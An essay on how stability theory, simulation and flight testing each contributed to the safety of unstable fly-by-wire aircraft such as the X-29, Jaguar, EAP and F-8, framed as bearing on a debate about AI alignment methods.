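# How Much Fly-by-Wire Safety Came from Theory, and How Much from Simulation and Flight Test

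## How a computer keeps an unstable aircraft flying, and how to assign credit for its safety

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's inputs go to a computer, which commands the control surfaces electrically. In older aircraft, rods, cables and hydraulic valves carry the movement of the stick to the wings and tail. NASA flew a digital version of fly-by-wire in 1972 on an F-8C Crusader fighter with an Apollo guidance computer, according to MiGFlug, a company that sells flights in military jets. The Crusader's airframe was stable without the computer, but engineers soon built airframes too unstable for any pilot to hold steady by hand. These aircraft stay in the air only because a computer moves their control surfaces many times a second. Some crashed during development, and several of the designs went on to serve in air forces for decades.

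The engineers who made these aircraft safe had a mathematical theory of feedback, along with simulators, ground rigs, duplicate computers and a cautious way of flight testing. How much each contributed matters to historians of aviation, and it also bears on a dispute in AI safety about how to achieve alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. On the theory-first view, researchers must understand how to make advanced AI safe before anyone builds it. On the iterate-and-test view, developers can achieve alignment by building successive systems and correcting the faults they find. Both sides can cite unstable aircraft as support, since the field had a theory and also a long record of tests and accidents.

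### Replacing natural stability with feedback

A statically stable aircraft tends to return to its steady-flight attitude after a gust disturbs it. When the nose pitches up, the wings and tail produce extra lift, which acts at a point called the aerodynamic centre. In a stable aircraft, this point is behind the centre of gravity, so the extra lift turns the nose back down. If the point is ahead of the centre of gravity, the extra lift turns the nose further up, which produces still more lift, and the disturbance grows. *Dynamics and Controls Flight Testing of the X-29A Airplane* (Gera, 1986) likened the X-29A, an unstable American research jet with forward-swept wings, to "a reversed weather vane".

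Designers accept the instability because natural stability adds drag. In a conventional layout, the tail pushes down to balance the wing (NASA's X-29 fact sheet, 2021), and the wing has to carry that load as well as the aircraft's weight. An airframe with relaxed static stability, which has little natural tendency to return to trim or tends to move away from it, avoids this added drag and can also turn its nose faster.

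Engineers express an aircraft's degree of instability as its static margin, the distance between the centre of gravity and the aerodynamic centre as a percentage of the wing's average front-to-back width, with a minus sign for unstable aircraft. Gera gives −5 percent for the remotely piloted HiMAT research vehicle, −8 percent for a modified F-16, and nearly −40 percent for the X-29.

A feedback loop provides the stability that the airframe no longer does. Gyroscopes measure how fast the nose is rotating, and accelerometers measure how hard the aircraft is accelerating. The computer compares these readings with what the pilot has asked for and applies a control law, the rule that turns pilot inputs and sensor readings into commands for the control surfaces. Hydraulic actuators move the surfaces, the sensors measure the aircraft's response, and the cycle repeats. If a gust lifts the nose, the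 computer commands a nose-down deflection before the pilot feels anything.

By NASA's figures, the X-29's computer sent up to 40 commands a second, or one every 25 milliseconds. The actuators were slower. *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, 2025) uses a model from NASA's records in which the slowest part of the actuator takes about 50 milliseconds to complete about 63 percent of a small movement. A faster computer would not have removed that lag.

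### How fast a disturbance grows

Over a second or so, an aircraft's pitching motion depends mainly on two quantities: the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and the pitch rate. In a stable aircraft they combine into an oscillation that dies away. In a statically unstable one the motion splits into a part that dies away and a part that grows in proportion to its own size. Call the growing part x and its growth rate p. Then

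dx/dt = p·x, which gives x(t) = x₀·e^(pt).

The time to double amplitude, T₂, is how long an uncorrected disturbance takes to double in size:

e^(p·T₂) = 2, so T₂ = ln 2 / p ≈ 0.693 / p.

The starting size x₀ cancels, so a small disturbance doubles as quickly as a large one. A growth rate of 5 per second gives a doubling time of 139 milliseconds.

The table gives the shortest doubling times for four research aircraft. The fly-by-wire Jaguar was a British attack aircraft that engineers deliberately made unstable, the X-31 was an American and German aircraft for extreme manoeuvres, and the Experimental Aircraft Programme (EAP) demonstrator was a British forerunner of the Eurofighter. The last two columns show how much an uncorrected disturbance grows in 250 milliseconds, a typical human reaction time, and in 25 milliseconds, one computer cycle at the X-29's rate.

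| Aircraft | Doubling time (ms) | Growth rate (per second) | Growth in 250 ms | Growth in 25 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly-by-wire Jaguar | 250 | 2.8 | 2.0 times | 7% |
| X-31 | 200 | 3.5 | 2.4 times | 9% |
| EAP demonstrator | 180 | 3.9 | 2.6 times | 10% |
| X-29 | 140 | 5.0 | 3.4 times | 13% |

A single doubling time, such as the X-29 figure, describes an aircraft at its most unstable. Gera gave that figure for the greatest air pressure the aircraft was expected to meet, before test pilots had explored the more critical parts of the flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes and angles at which an aircraft may fly. Grauer's growth rates imply doubling times of about 135 milliseconds at Mach 0.9 and 8,000 feet, 116 at the flight condition that required the designers' hardest calculations, and 460 on the landing approach.

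According to MiGFlug, a commercial site, a person takes roughly 200 to 300 milliseconds to perceive something and respond. That figure is loose, and a pilot who anticipates does better than one who only reacts. Even so, by the time the pilot's hand began to move, a disturbance would have doubled in the Jaguar at its worst and more than tripled in the X-29, so the pilot would be responding to its earlier, smaller size.

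People can fly aircraft with milder instability, as the Wright brothers did. Rogers Smith, a NASA test pilot, writes in the foreword to Johnsen's *Sweeping Forward* (2013), a history of the X-29, that the jet was considerably more unstable in pitch than the Wright Flyer. Manual control becomes impossible when an aircraft diverges too quickly. The control engineer Gunter Stein made this the theme of his lecture *Respect the Unstable* (2003), arguing that most of the dangerous uses of automatic control involve systems that diverge too violently for anyone to steer by hand.

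Doubling time is only a rough guide to difficulty. The X-59, NASA's quiet supersonic aircraft, has a worst-case doubling time of about 224 milliseconds, roughly twice that of the X-29 at its design point. Grauer still judges its control design not much easier, because its long body bends and vibrates at about half the frequency of the X-29's. The control law has to act fast enough to stop the divergence without shaking the structure, and on the X-59 those two limits are close together.

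### How the loop can fail

Feedback can itself make an aircraft unstable if the correction is too strong or arrives too late, so engineers leave room for error in both. The gain margin is the smallest error in the feedback's strength that would make the controlled aircraft unstable, and the phase margin is the equivalent for its timing. Flight control systems are typically required to have margins of 6 decibels of gain, which is a factor of two, and 45 degrees of phase, which is an eighth of a cycle.

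The feedback gain for an unstable aircraft has both a lower and an upper limit, with a gain margin on each side. If the gain is too low, the aircraft diverges, and if it is too high, the aircraft oscillates. A stable aircraft can fly with weak feedback because it can fly with none. In a model of the X-29 at Mach 0.9 and 8,000 feet, Grauer found that the gain could fall by 6.8 decibels or rise by 5.0 before the system became unstable, and that the phase margin was 35 degrees. At the frequency where that phase margin applies, 35 degrees equals about 43 milliseconds of extra delay, less than two of the computer's cycles.

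These margins assume that a surface moves as commanded, but every actuator has a top speed. Rate limiting occurs when the control law commands a surface to move faster than its actuator can move it, so the surface lags behind the command. If an actuator can move a surface at 60 degrees a second and the computer commands a change of 30 degrees, the surface takes half a second to get there, which is two and a half doubling times for the X-31. This lag delays and weakens the feedback when the aircraft most needs it, and the problem does not appear in an analysis that ignores the actuator's top speed.

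The pilot is also part of a loop. In a pilot-induced oscillation, the pilot and the aircraft react to each other out of step, which sustains or worsens the aircraft's swings. The pilot pulls, the aircraft responds late, and the pilot pulls harder and then has to push. This problem is older than fly-by-wire. A US National Academies study reports 15 such incidents in the 1960 testing of the Saab J-35, a Swedish fighter, and in seven of them the pilot was flying the type for the first time. The usual immediate remedy is to let go of the stick so the aircraft's own stability can end the swing. In an unstable fly-by-wire aircraft, that stability comes from the computer and the actuators, so letting go may not help if the control surfaces are already moving at their rate limit.

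Finally, the system has to keep working when parts fail. If all the computers on an aircraft with the X-29's worst doubling time stopped at once, a pitch error of a tenth of a degree would reach ten degrees in just under a second. Designers therefore install several channels, each with its own sensors and computer, and add redundancy management, the logic that compares the channels and selects which to use. The X-29 carried three digital computers, each with an analogue backup, and if one digital computer failed, the other two took over. Duplication protects against broken parts, but it protects much less against a software error when every channel runs the same program.

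### Which method deserves the credit

Engineers deal with these hazards in five ways. In stability analysis, they use equations to compute growth rates, margins and flying-qualities criteria, which predict whether a pilot will find the aircraft's response controllable and precise. They also test with real parts and real pilots in ground rigs and simulators. An iron bird, for instance, connects the aircraft's actual actuators, hydraulics and flight computers to a simulated airframe. Redundancy protects against component failures, and software testing is used to find faulty code. In envelope expansion, test pilots increase speed, altitude and angle of attack in small steps, and engineers check the results of each step before the next. If an aircraft still crashes, investigators work out why, and designers change the control law, the hardware or the operating rules.

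The credit for finding each hazard should depend on which method found it first, whether another method could have found it earlier, and how much expense or harm the discovery involved.

Asking only which method found a fault first is misleading. Analysis comes early in a programme, and an error that an engineer corrects at a desk in an afternoon seldom appears in the histories, whereas a crash always does. A count of famous discoveries will therefore favour flight testing and accidents unless it makes some allowance for the faults that never reached the aircraft. Asking whether another method could have found the fault sooner corrects part of this bias, provided we consider only the data and tools that people had at the time. The consequences of each fault also matter, because the methods differ so much in what they put at risk. A fault may lead to a week of recalculation, a year's delay,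 the loss of an aircraft or the death of a pilot.

It will often be hard to divide the credit between theory, simulation and flight test. The simulator that supported the X-29's flights contained a full set of the aircraft's flight control computers, and the team compared each flight with predictions from analysis and simulation. Under Gera's rules, an unexplained difference was enough to stop the team from expanding the flight envelope. When a team catches a fault this way, the flight reveals it, but the team recognises it only because it has a prediction to compare with the result. Gera still considered flight testing decisive because it "separated the real from the imagined problems".

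Crediting theory is also difficult because a theory can exist without anyone on the project using it. Sometimes there is no theory to use. *How Did It Become Obvious That An Airplane Should Be Inherently Stable?*, an essay in Invention & Technology, argues that designers could hardly have settled whether aircraft ought to be stable without the long experience of piloted flight that the Wrights' unstable machine made possible.

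The X-29 is a different case. Its design teams could not meet the military margins and, in Stein's recollection, which Grauer quotes, "argued for years" over what one team or another was doing wrong. Stein later showed that a short calculation accounts for the trouble. It rests on a theorem called the Bode sensitivity integral. Let S be the factor by which the feedback loop shrinks or magnifies disturbances at frequency ω. Then, for an aircraft with one unstable growth rate p,

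∫ ln|S| dω = π·p, taken over all frequencies from zero upwards.

For a stable aircraft the right-hand side is zero, so any suppression at some frequencies comes back as an equal amount of magnification at others. For an unstable aircraft the magnification has to exceed the suppression, and by more the faster the aircraft diverges. It also has to fit below the frequency Ωₐ at which the hardware stops responding usefully. If the designers want good control up to a frequency Ω₁, Stein's simplified loop has a peak magnification of

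M = e^((π·p + Ω₁)/Ωₐ).

With the X-29's values (p = 6, Ω₁ = 3 and Ωₐ = 40, all in radians per second), the peak is about 1.7. Guaranteeing a phase margin of 45 degrees requires a peak of 1.3 or less, and at 1.7 the guaranteed margin drops to about 34 degrees. The actual margin can be larger, but anyone who had done this calculation at the start would have expected trouble.

Stein did the calculation afterwards, however, when he already knew the outcome. Grauer later reworked the example and confirmed the value of 40, but found that the limit came mainly from the actuators in combination with the control law, rather than from structural vibration and the computer's sampling rate, as Stein had thought. Nobody could therefore have known the limit before there was a control law. Grauer suggests that an engineer at the start of the project would probably have used the actuator's own figure of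 20, which gives a far too pessimistic peak of about 3.0. The teams could have learned early that their margins would be thin, and avoided much of the quarrel, but they would still have needed detailed models to learn how thin. Instead, the discovery took years of argument and ended in a relaxed specification, with no accident.

The word "safe", too, covers two claims that need different evidence. One is that a computer can stabilise the aircraft at all. Experts doubted this of the X-29. When Smith joined the programme in 1982, he read several letters urging the team not to fly it because it was too unstable. Analysis can do much to resolve this kind of doubt, and a modest number of flights can settle it.

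The other claim is that a fleet in service will rarely crash, in all weathers, with ordinary pilots and ageing parts. A test programme gives little evidence for that. Grauer counts 374 X-29 test flights between 1984 and 1992, and neither aircraft was lost; both are now on display. If all the flights had been alike, this record would establish with 95 percent confidence only that the loss rate was no worse than about one in 125 flights. At that rate, an air force with 200 aircraft, each due to fly 150 times a year, would lose about 140 of them within the year. By the same reasoning, it would take about 300,000 flights without a loss to show that losses are rarer than one in 100,000 flights, and no test programme flies nearly that many.

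## What stability analysis established before flight

Before anyone built an unstable aircraft, engineers could work out whether a computer had any chance of holding it steady. This depends mainly on how fast the airframe diverges and how late the corrections arrive. The faster it diverges, the shorter the delay must be.

### How much delay feedback can tolerate

Take x again as the growing part of the pitching motion and p as its growth rate. The computer measures x and applies a correction of strength k, the feedback gain, which takes effect after a delay of τ seconds. The disturbance then changes at the rate

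dx/dt = p·x(t) − k·x(t − τ).

With no delay, any gain above p makes the disturbance shrink. With a delay, the computer responds to the disturbance as it was a moment earlier. A strong correction therefore continues after the nose has returned to its correct position, pushing it past that point and starting the next swing.

At the boundary between swings that die away and swings that grow, x oscillates at constant size with some frequency ω. Substituting such an oscillation into the equation gives two conditions:

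p = k·cos(ωτ) and ω = k·sin(ωτ).

One solution is ω = 0 with k = p, which is the lowest workable gain. Dividing the second condition by the first gives tan(ωτ) = ω/p, and the solution with ωτ between 0 and 90 degrees sets the highest workable gain. That solution exists only if p·τ is less than 1. With a longer delay, any gain strong enough to stop the divergence is too strong for the delay, so no gain works.

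The table applies this to an aircraft with a doubling time of 0.25 seconds (p = 2.77 per second), like the fly-by-wire Jaguar at its most unstable.

| Delay (s) | Gains that work (per second) | Room each way from the best gain | Largest phase margin at any gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.8 to 30 | 10.3 dB | 48° |
| 0.10 | 2.8 to 14 | 7.0 dB | 33° |
| 0.20 | 2.8 to 6.2 | 3.5 dB | 13° |
| 0.30 | 2.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 dB | 3° |
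| over 0.36 | none | none | none |

With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the best gain is about 6.2, and the actual gain can differ from that by a factor of 2.2 in either direction before the aircraft becomes unstable. Doubling the delay cuts that factor to 1.5.

With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the loop can meet the customary 6-decibel gain margin, but no gain gives it a 45-degree phase margin. That requires a delay of no more than about 59 milliseconds, a little under a quarter of the doubling time. The X-29's worst doubling time was 140 to 150 milliseconds, so the same fraction would limit the delay to 33 to 35 milliseconds. One cycle of its computer took 25 milliseconds.

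The condition on p·τ also explains why people cannot fly such aircraft by hand. The longest tolerable delay for the X-29 is about 200 milliseconds, which is at the fast end of human reaction times. A pilot with a reaction time of 250 milliseconds could in principle keep the Jaguar stable, but would have to judge the strength of every correction to within about a quarter.

Real control laws do better than this one because they also respond to how fast the disturbance is changing. Engineers call this phase lead. The computer acts on where the nose is going, which makes up for some of the delay. AGARD's *Handling Qualities of Unstable Highly Augmented Aircraft*, a 1991 report by a working group of NATO's aerospace research advisers, records that the X-29 needed a great deal of phase lead. But a computer that responds to rapid changes also responds to sensor noise and structural vibration.

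### What the customary margins allow for

A gain margin of 6 decibels and a phase margin of 45 degrees allow for differences between the aircraft that engineers analysed and the one that flies. If the control surfaces are twice as powerful as the wind tunnel indicated, the feedback is twice as strong as intended, and a gain margin of 6 decibels is just enough to cover the error. The phase margin allows for delays that the designers left out or underestimated. The amount of extra delay it allows depends on the aircraft. In the X-29 model at Mach 0.9 and 8,000 feet, 45 degrees would have allowed about 55 milliseconds.

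Theory does not single out these two numbers. Analysis gives a design's margin, but the margin it needs depends on how wrong the data might be, which engineers judge from experience. Grauer notes that the military levels are meant to cover all the changes and wear that a service fleet goes through over an aircraft's whole life. The X-59's engineers therefore worked out lower requirements for a research aircraft with one mission.

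The X-29's engineers had gone further and, according to AGARD, halved the required margins to 3 decibels, for a gain that is too high, and 22.5 degrees of phase. At the flight condition above, 22.5 degrees corresponds to a delay of about 27 milliseconds, hardly more than one computer cycle. The control system needed one small gain change during the flight tests and otherwise performed satisfactorily throughout the envelope. But AGARD insists that such small margins were acceptable only on a research aircraft whose engineers monitored the control system in real time on every flight, so measurement in flight compensated for the reduced design margins.

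Grauer's models of the X-29's digital control system fall short of the original margin requirement only in fast flight at low altitude, where the air pressure makes the airframe diverge fastest. The phase margin is 49 degrees on the landing approach and 45 degrees at Mach 0.7 and 20,000 feet, and the gain margins in both cases are above 8 decibels.

A more serious weakness is that each margin allows for only one kind of error at a time. In the worked example, with a gain of 6.2 and a delay of 0.1 seconds, the loop remains stable if either the gain rises by half or the delay grows by 0.05 seconds. If both happen together, the loop becomes unstable, because the gain is then 9.3 and the highest stable gain at a delay of 0.15 seconds is 8.8.

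British engineers were unsure of the aerodynamic data for the fly-by-wire Jaguar, so they required the loop to withstand whole areas of combined gain and phase error, instead of checking the usual two separate points. A single figure, the reciprocal of the loop's peak magnification of disturbances, can also measure how near the loop comes to instability under any combination of the two errors. Typical recommendations for this figure in other aerospace work are between 0.5 and 0.75. In Grauer's models, the X-29 had about 0.77 on the landing approach but only 0.37 in its worst case, a much bigger shortfall than the separate gain and phase margins of 5 decibels and 35 degrees suggest.

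### A limit that no control law removes

The Bode sensitivity integral explains why the X-29's design teams could not meet the full specification, and Grauer demonstrates it using the jet's analogue backup system at Mach 0.7.

He built up the model of the control loop in stages. With only the actuators, the airframe and the basic control law, the phase margin was 40 degrees. Adding the lags of the pitch-rate sensor and of the filters that block structural vibration cut it to 25 degrees, and a lead network then raised it to 39. At every stage he computed the integral and got 3.05π, to every decimal place he printed, because the airframe's growth rate of 3.05 per second fixed its value. Each change to the control law moved the magnification of disturbances from some frequencies to others without reducing the total.

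The X-59's designers had less room for adjustment than the X-29's. The X-59 uses the same pitch actuator as the X-29 and the production F-16, but its structure starts to vibrate at about 33 radians per second, against about 70 for the X-29. The designers could not use a simple lead network like the one that fixed the X-29's backup system, because it would have affected the frequencies at which the long fuselage bends. Grauer examined linear models of the aircraft at 203 flight conditions, all with the loading that makes it most unstable. Over much of the envelope, the phase margin was around 40 degrees and the smaller of the two gain margins was 5 or 6 decibels. He judged these margins adequate, though not all of them reach the traditional figures.

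The integral worked less well as a forecasting tool. A guess at the hardware's useful frequency range from the actuator alone would have been too pessimistic for the X-29. A guess for the X-59, based on the same actuator and on experience with the X-29, was too optimistic. Grauer concludes that the method is too imprecise for setting design margins, which engineers should still compute from detailed models at each flight condition.

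The X-29 teams also could not have learned from the theorem whether the aircraft would be safe with smaller margins. The theorem implied that the aircraft could not meet the military specification, but it flew for eight years without doing so.

### What linear analysis leaves out

All of these calculations are linear, meaning they treat every effect as proportional to its cause. In them, a disturbance ten times larger produces a correction ten times larger, with the same stability margins. Real actuators have a top speed, and once a correction requires them to move faster than that, the size of the disturbance strongly affects stability.

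The simple model can show how much. Suppose the correction can build up by at most R in each second. Even if the computer reacts instantly and the actuator moves flat out from the start, the disturbance follows

x(t) = (x₀ − R/p²)·e^(pt) + (R/p²)·(1 + pt).

If the initial disturbance x₀ is smaller than R/p², the first term is negative and eventually outweighs the second, so the nose comes back. If x₀ is larger, the aircraft diverges under any control law. The limit is inversely proportional to the square of the growth rate, so with identical actuators, the largest disturbance an aircraft with the X-29's doubling time could recover from would be about a third of the Jaguar's limit. This is one reason the X-29's canards, the small wings ahead of its main ones, had to be able to move at about 100 degrees a second.

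So engineers can analyze rate limits mathematically when the model is this small. The X-29's complete pitch control system was of 48th order, meaning it took 48 linked first-order equations to describe, and nobody solves a non-linear system of that size by hand. Engineers have to simulate it and think to try the inputs that would expose the problem.

The designers of the Tornado, a British, German and Italian strike aircraft, did not anticipate every problem. Its airframe was just about stable, but a powerful electronic system shaped its responses. AGARD describes an incident in which the two tail surfaces, which controlled both pitch and roll, reached their limits at slightly different rates. The difference rolled the aircraft without any command from the pilot, who had no control power left to stop it, and a combined pitch and roll oscillation developed. The designers then added limiters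 that reserved some tail movement for roll. The aircraft was still prone to pilot-induced oscillation when pilots made large, fast inputs at low and medium speeds, and the team discovered this in flight rather than during design. Rate limiting also played a part in the crashes of the Swedish Gripen in 1989 and the American YF-22 in 1992.

According to the account of the Jaguar and the EAP in the same volume, designers must run complete non-linear models alongside the linear analysis and push them to extremes, because saturation "may be catastrophic". So by 1991 engineers knew where linear analysis stopped being reliable, largely from problems that had already occurred in aircraft.

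Stability analysis also depends on accurate aerodynamic data, without which even a correct calculation gives the wrong margins. On the Mirage 2000 and the Rafale, two unstable French fighters, engineers made many changes to the control system because they had learned more about how the bare airframe behaved. Dassault's designers therefore used linear techniques only in the very first stages of the work.

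Designers can guard against this if they know which figures are unreliable. The X-31 had three paddles that moved into the engine exhaust and turned the thrust by up to 10 degrees, which kept the aircraft controllable after its wings had stalled. Its designers were unsure how much turning force the paddles would produce, so they made the control law tolerate large errors in the thrust-vectoring data. An error in that force acts as an error in gain. In the worked example, a loop with a delay of 0.1 seconds can tolerate a force 2.2 times larger or smaller than predicted, but doubling the delay reduces that factor to 1.5, so wide tolerances require short delays. The X-31 was hardest to stabilise at high subsonic speeds, where the team added filters to meet the customary military margins. The more unstable X-29 had been unable to meet those margins.

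### Putting the pilot into the calculation

The margins discussed so far apply to the computer's loop. An aircraft can have excellent margins with nobody touching the stick and still oscillate when a pilot tries to hold it on a runway centreline. Pilots are hard to model because they change their behaviour as a task gets harder. Engineers therefore mostly use flying-qualities criteria, which set limits on the aircraft's response to the stick, instead of trying to predict what a pilot will do.

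Some of the most successful came from another problem with the Tornado. After many hours of flight testing during development, the aircraft went into a pitch oscillation on landing. It took an unusual combination of conditions and pilot inputs to set it off. Investigators traced the oscillation to filters in the pitch control system that made the response lag too far behind the stick, and changing the filters fixed it.

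John Gibson, an engineer at British Aerospace, studied the oscillation and derived criteria from it. As a pilot moves the stick back and forth faster and faster, the nose lags further behind, until at some frequency it is half a cycle late. A pilot who then pushes whenever the nose is high will add to the swing instead of stopping it. Gibson set limits on how strongly the aircraft may respond at that frequency and on how steeply the lag grows around it. The second limit matters because a worried pilot tends to move the stick faster. A pure delay of 0.1 seconds adds 36 degrees of lag for every extra cycle per second, and sluggish filters can add more. Another criterion measures how far the nose drops back when the pilot centres the stick after a pull, which affects how precisely the pilot can aim.

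The lag that caused the Tornado's oscillation came from filters its designers had specified, so they could have calculated it before the first flight. But they lacked a reliable figure for how much lag was too much. Some guidance did exist in a criterion published in 1970 by Peter Neal and Rogers Smith, the test pilot who later flew the X-29. They based it on trials in an in-flight simulator, an aircraft whose computers make it respond like a different one. It is hard to say whether this criterion would have caught the Tornado's fault, because the fault appeared so rarely.

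British Aerospace applied Gibson's criteria to the fly-by-wire Jaguar and then to the EAP. The design separated stabilising the airframe from shaping the response the pilot felt, which earlier systems had tended to mix. A fairly simple, conventional feedback loop stabilised the airframe, and a more elaborate filter between the stick and the loop shaped the response. Because the filter was outside the loop, engineers could adjust it without reducing the stability margin, as long as it did not drive the control surfaces to their limits. The Jaguar made 96 flights and the EAP 259, and neither showed any pilot-induced oscillation.

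That is a good record, though 355 flights cannot rule out a rare fault. If one flight in a hundred had set off an oscillation, the chance of seeing none would have been about 3 percent, but at one flight in a thousand it would have been about 70 percent. The comparison with earlier aircraft is stronger evidence. AGARD lists the Space Shuttle, the F-16, the YF-17, the F-18 and the Tornado as early electronic designs with significant flying problems during development. Its list of later successes includes the EAP, but also the X-29, the Mirage 2000 and the Rafale. Designers everywhere were learning in those years, so Gibson's criteria cannot explain all of the improvement. The AGARD working group reported that his company's approach had brought complete freedom from such oscillations, but Gibson was a member of that group.

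The X-29 tested a different criterion, Neal–Smith. At first pilots found the aircraft's pitch response sluggish and rated it 5, on a scale where 1 is best and 10 is worst. Engineers made the stick stiffer and halved its travel, which improved the rating to between 3 and 4. They then used a method based on the Neal–Smith criterion to double the initial pitch acceleration, without changing the inner loops that kept the aircraft stable, and the rating improved to about 2. The criterion helped engineers find the right fix, but it had not prevented the problem, which pilots reported from flight.

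Criteria could also mislead. The X-29 took 230 milliseconds to respond in roll, which by the military specification and earlier experience should have made it unpleasant to fly, but pilots rated its roll control good to excellent. Much of the delay came from the mechanism that gives the stick its feel, and pilots seem to mind that kind of delay less. On the Space Shuttle, a criterion that limited how far the pitch rate could overshoot prevented designers from curing the slow response of the flight path. AGARD considers that limit inconsistent with earlier flying-qualities research. Its working group agreed unanimously that no single criterion is enough, and advised designers to check several or even all of them, since one often exposes a deficiency that another misses.

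### Whether the choice of design method mattered

Engineers can design a control law in several ways. Classical methods shape one feedback loop at a time, using its frequency response. Optimal control computes the gains that minimise a chosen quantity, such as a weighted sum of errors and control-surface movements. Other methods search directly for a law that tolerates a stated range of errors.

In *Flight Control Design – Best Practices* (2000), a NATO task group looked for a correlation between the choice of design method and past problems or successes, and found none.

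All the methods are branches of the same feedback theory, and no team tried to fly a highly unstable jet without a stability analysis. Comparing these teams therefore cannot show how they would have fared without theory. The finding does not establish that theory mattered little, or that testing and repair made these aircraft safe whatever the engineers had calculated. The worked example gives some idea of the risk of working without theory. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the workable gains for a Jaguar-like aircraft run from 2.8 to 6.2, and a team that had to find that range by trial would have risked an aircraft with each wrong guess.

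It is more plausible that any sound method worked once engineers applied the right criteria. The X-29 supports this. In the lecture that Grauer quotes, Stein recalled that the design groups which studied the aircraft, using every tool they had, all reached the same conclusion about its margins, as would be expected if the airframe and its hardware set the limit. The British and French programmes also support this. British Aerospace found standard classical methods "entirely adequate" for the EAP, even though the aircraft had two sets of pitch surfaces to coordinate. Dassault relied on simulation and on criteria expressed as responses over time. AGARD counts both companies' aircraft as successes.

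Specialists in digital control designed the F-18's first control system on their own. It was very complex, with a long delay and poor handling. The F-18 became an excellent aircraft after experts in flying qualities and aerodynamics joined the team and the system went through several major revisions. The new members knew what pilots need from an aircraft. The original team lacked these criteria, and no method of computing gains provides them.

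This second reading still oversimplifies the work. Gibson found his criteria by studying an oscillation in a real aircraft, and Neal and Smith found theirs by having pilots fly a simulated range of good and bad aircraft. Engineers could then apply the results to aircraft that did not yet exist, as British Aerospace did with the Jaguar, but the criteria themselves depended on earlier flying. The Tornado's remaining tendencies, which came from rate limits in its hardware, also show that a sound method and a good criterion for small movements can still leave a fault that appears in large ones. The NATO group's evidence came from past programmes that differed in budget, experience and difficulty, and no air force has had two teams design the same fighter's control laws by different methods to allow a direct comparison.

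## What iron birds and simulators found, and what they missed

Engineers use rigs and simulators to study much of what linear analysis leaves out, such as control surfaces that reach their limits, computers that fail mid-manoeuvre, and pilots who do something unexpected. Every test replaces part of the aircraft with calculation, and the faults it can reveal depend on which parts are real.

### How each kind of test works

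In a hardware-in-the-loop simulation, the flight computer is real and a second computer calculates how the rest of the aircraft would behave. The second computer holds the simulated aircraft's speed, attitude and rate of rotation. From these it works out what the gyroscopes and accelerometers would measure, and it sends those readings to the flight computer as electrical signals. The flight computer applies its control law and sends back commands for the control surfaces. The second computer then calculates the forces on the airframe, moves the simulation forward by a short time step Δt, and starts again:

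new state = old state + Δt × rate of change.

The simulation has to run in real time, because the flight computer does not pause for a slow one. Engineers can find signals with the wrong sign and mistakes in timing and scaling, and they can disconnect a sensor to find bad responses to its failure. They cannot find errors in their aerodynamic data, because the simulation uses the same data. The simulation may also add delay, which reduces the phase margin and could make a sound design look poor.

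An iron bird also has the real actuators and hydraulics, so friction, slack in the linkages and limits on actuator speed affect the results without anyone having to model them. But because the rig stands on a hangar floor, its structure doesn't bend as it would in the air, and nothing pushes on the control surfaces unless engineers add machinery to imitate the airflow.

A piloted ground simulator adds a pilot, a cockpit, controls and usually a picture of the outside world. Some simulators sit on platforms that can tilt and jolt the pilot but can move only a short distance. Engineers use simulators to look for pilot-induced oscillations and for failures that become dangerous only when the pilot reacts. They can also use an iron bird with a working cockpit for this.

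In an in-flight simulator the motion is real, and a computer changes how the aircraft responds. Take rolling as an example. Let r be the roll rate, s the pilot's stick input and δ the deflection of the ailerons, the surfaces that roll the aircraft. In simplified form, the host aircraft and the aircraft it imitates behave as follows:

host: dr/dt = −a·r + b·δ

target: dr/dt = −A·r + B·s

Here a and A describe how quickly each aircraft's roll dies away, b is the power of the host's ailerons, and B is the target's sensitivity to the stick. Setting the two right-hand sides equal gives the aileron deflection that the computer must command:

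δ = [(a − A)·r + B·s] / b.

Doubling B in the software makes the aircraft twice as sensitive for the pilot without any change to the airframe. Baillie and Morgan (1989), in *An In-flight Investigation into the Relationships Among Control Sensitivity, Control Bandwidth*, used this method in a Canadian Bell 205 helicopter. In one phase, they varied the roll response and kept the other axes constant, so that any change in the pilots' opinions would come from roll alone. A safety pilot can take over if a configuration turns out badly. The method fails when the formula requires more aileron, or faster aileron movement, than the host aircraft can provide. The host's delays also add to those of the aircraft it is imitating.

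### What NASA's F-8 team caught on the ground

The F-8 programme relied on ground testing more than most, because the team removed every mechanical link between the stick and the control surfaces before the first flight. They could have kept the links and switched on the computer only after climbing to a safe height. According to NASA (1975), removing the links forced the team to gain complete confidence in the system from simulation alone. The aircraft had one digital channel, built around the Apollo computer, with a three-channel analogue system as a backup.

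The iron bird was a second F-8C with a full set of flight-qualified control equipment, which also served as spares for the aircraft that flew. A hybrid computer simulated the rest. Its digital half calculated the aerodynamics, and its analogue half calculated the bending of the structure. Gary Krier, the project pilot, had spent more than 200 hours in this rig before he took off on 25 May 1972, according to Tomayko's *Computers Take Flight* (2000). The six pilots in the programme's first phase flew a total of 58 hours over 42 flights.

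The team ran simpler tests before using the iron bird. Early simulations showed that the computer needed to sample its inputs 25 to 50 times a second. A later simulation, run entirely in software with an imitation of the Apollo computer, let engineers watch variables inside the flight program. They saw that fast rolls used up computing time because signals from the motion sensors kept interrupting the computer.

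Engineers also connected the real Apollo computer to a simulated F-8C, with a hand controller from the lunar module in place of the aircraft's stick. The Apollo electronics could distinguish only 45 positions between a centred stick and full deflection, so a smooth pull reached the computer as a series of steps. The lunar module controller was crude enough to hide this fault. When the team ran the iron bird with the aircraft's own stick, they noticed it immediately because each step made the actuators jerk.

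Smoothing the computer's output would have slowed the whole feedback loop, so the team wrote a filter for the pilot's input instead. The fix hardly affected the schedule because the computer's permanent memory had not yet been manufactured. The team could have anticipated at least part of this fault with simple arithmetic. With the original roll setting, one step of the stick moved the ailerons by 1.04 degrees, so the slowest roll a pilot could command at 250 knots was about 8 degrees a second. An analysis that treats the stick signal as continuous misses this limit.

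Another discovery needed both the hardware and a pilot. The Apollo computer had extensive checks for its own failures, but they did not cover certain bits in its output. In piloted runs on the iron bird, the team first saw that a failure in one of these bits could become hazardous when a pilot reacted to it normally. They added circuits to prevent the condition or, where they could not, to switch to the backup. Engineers could in principle have found the hazard on paper by listing every bit and every likely reaction, but they would have had to know which reactions were normal, and the piloted runs showed them this directly.

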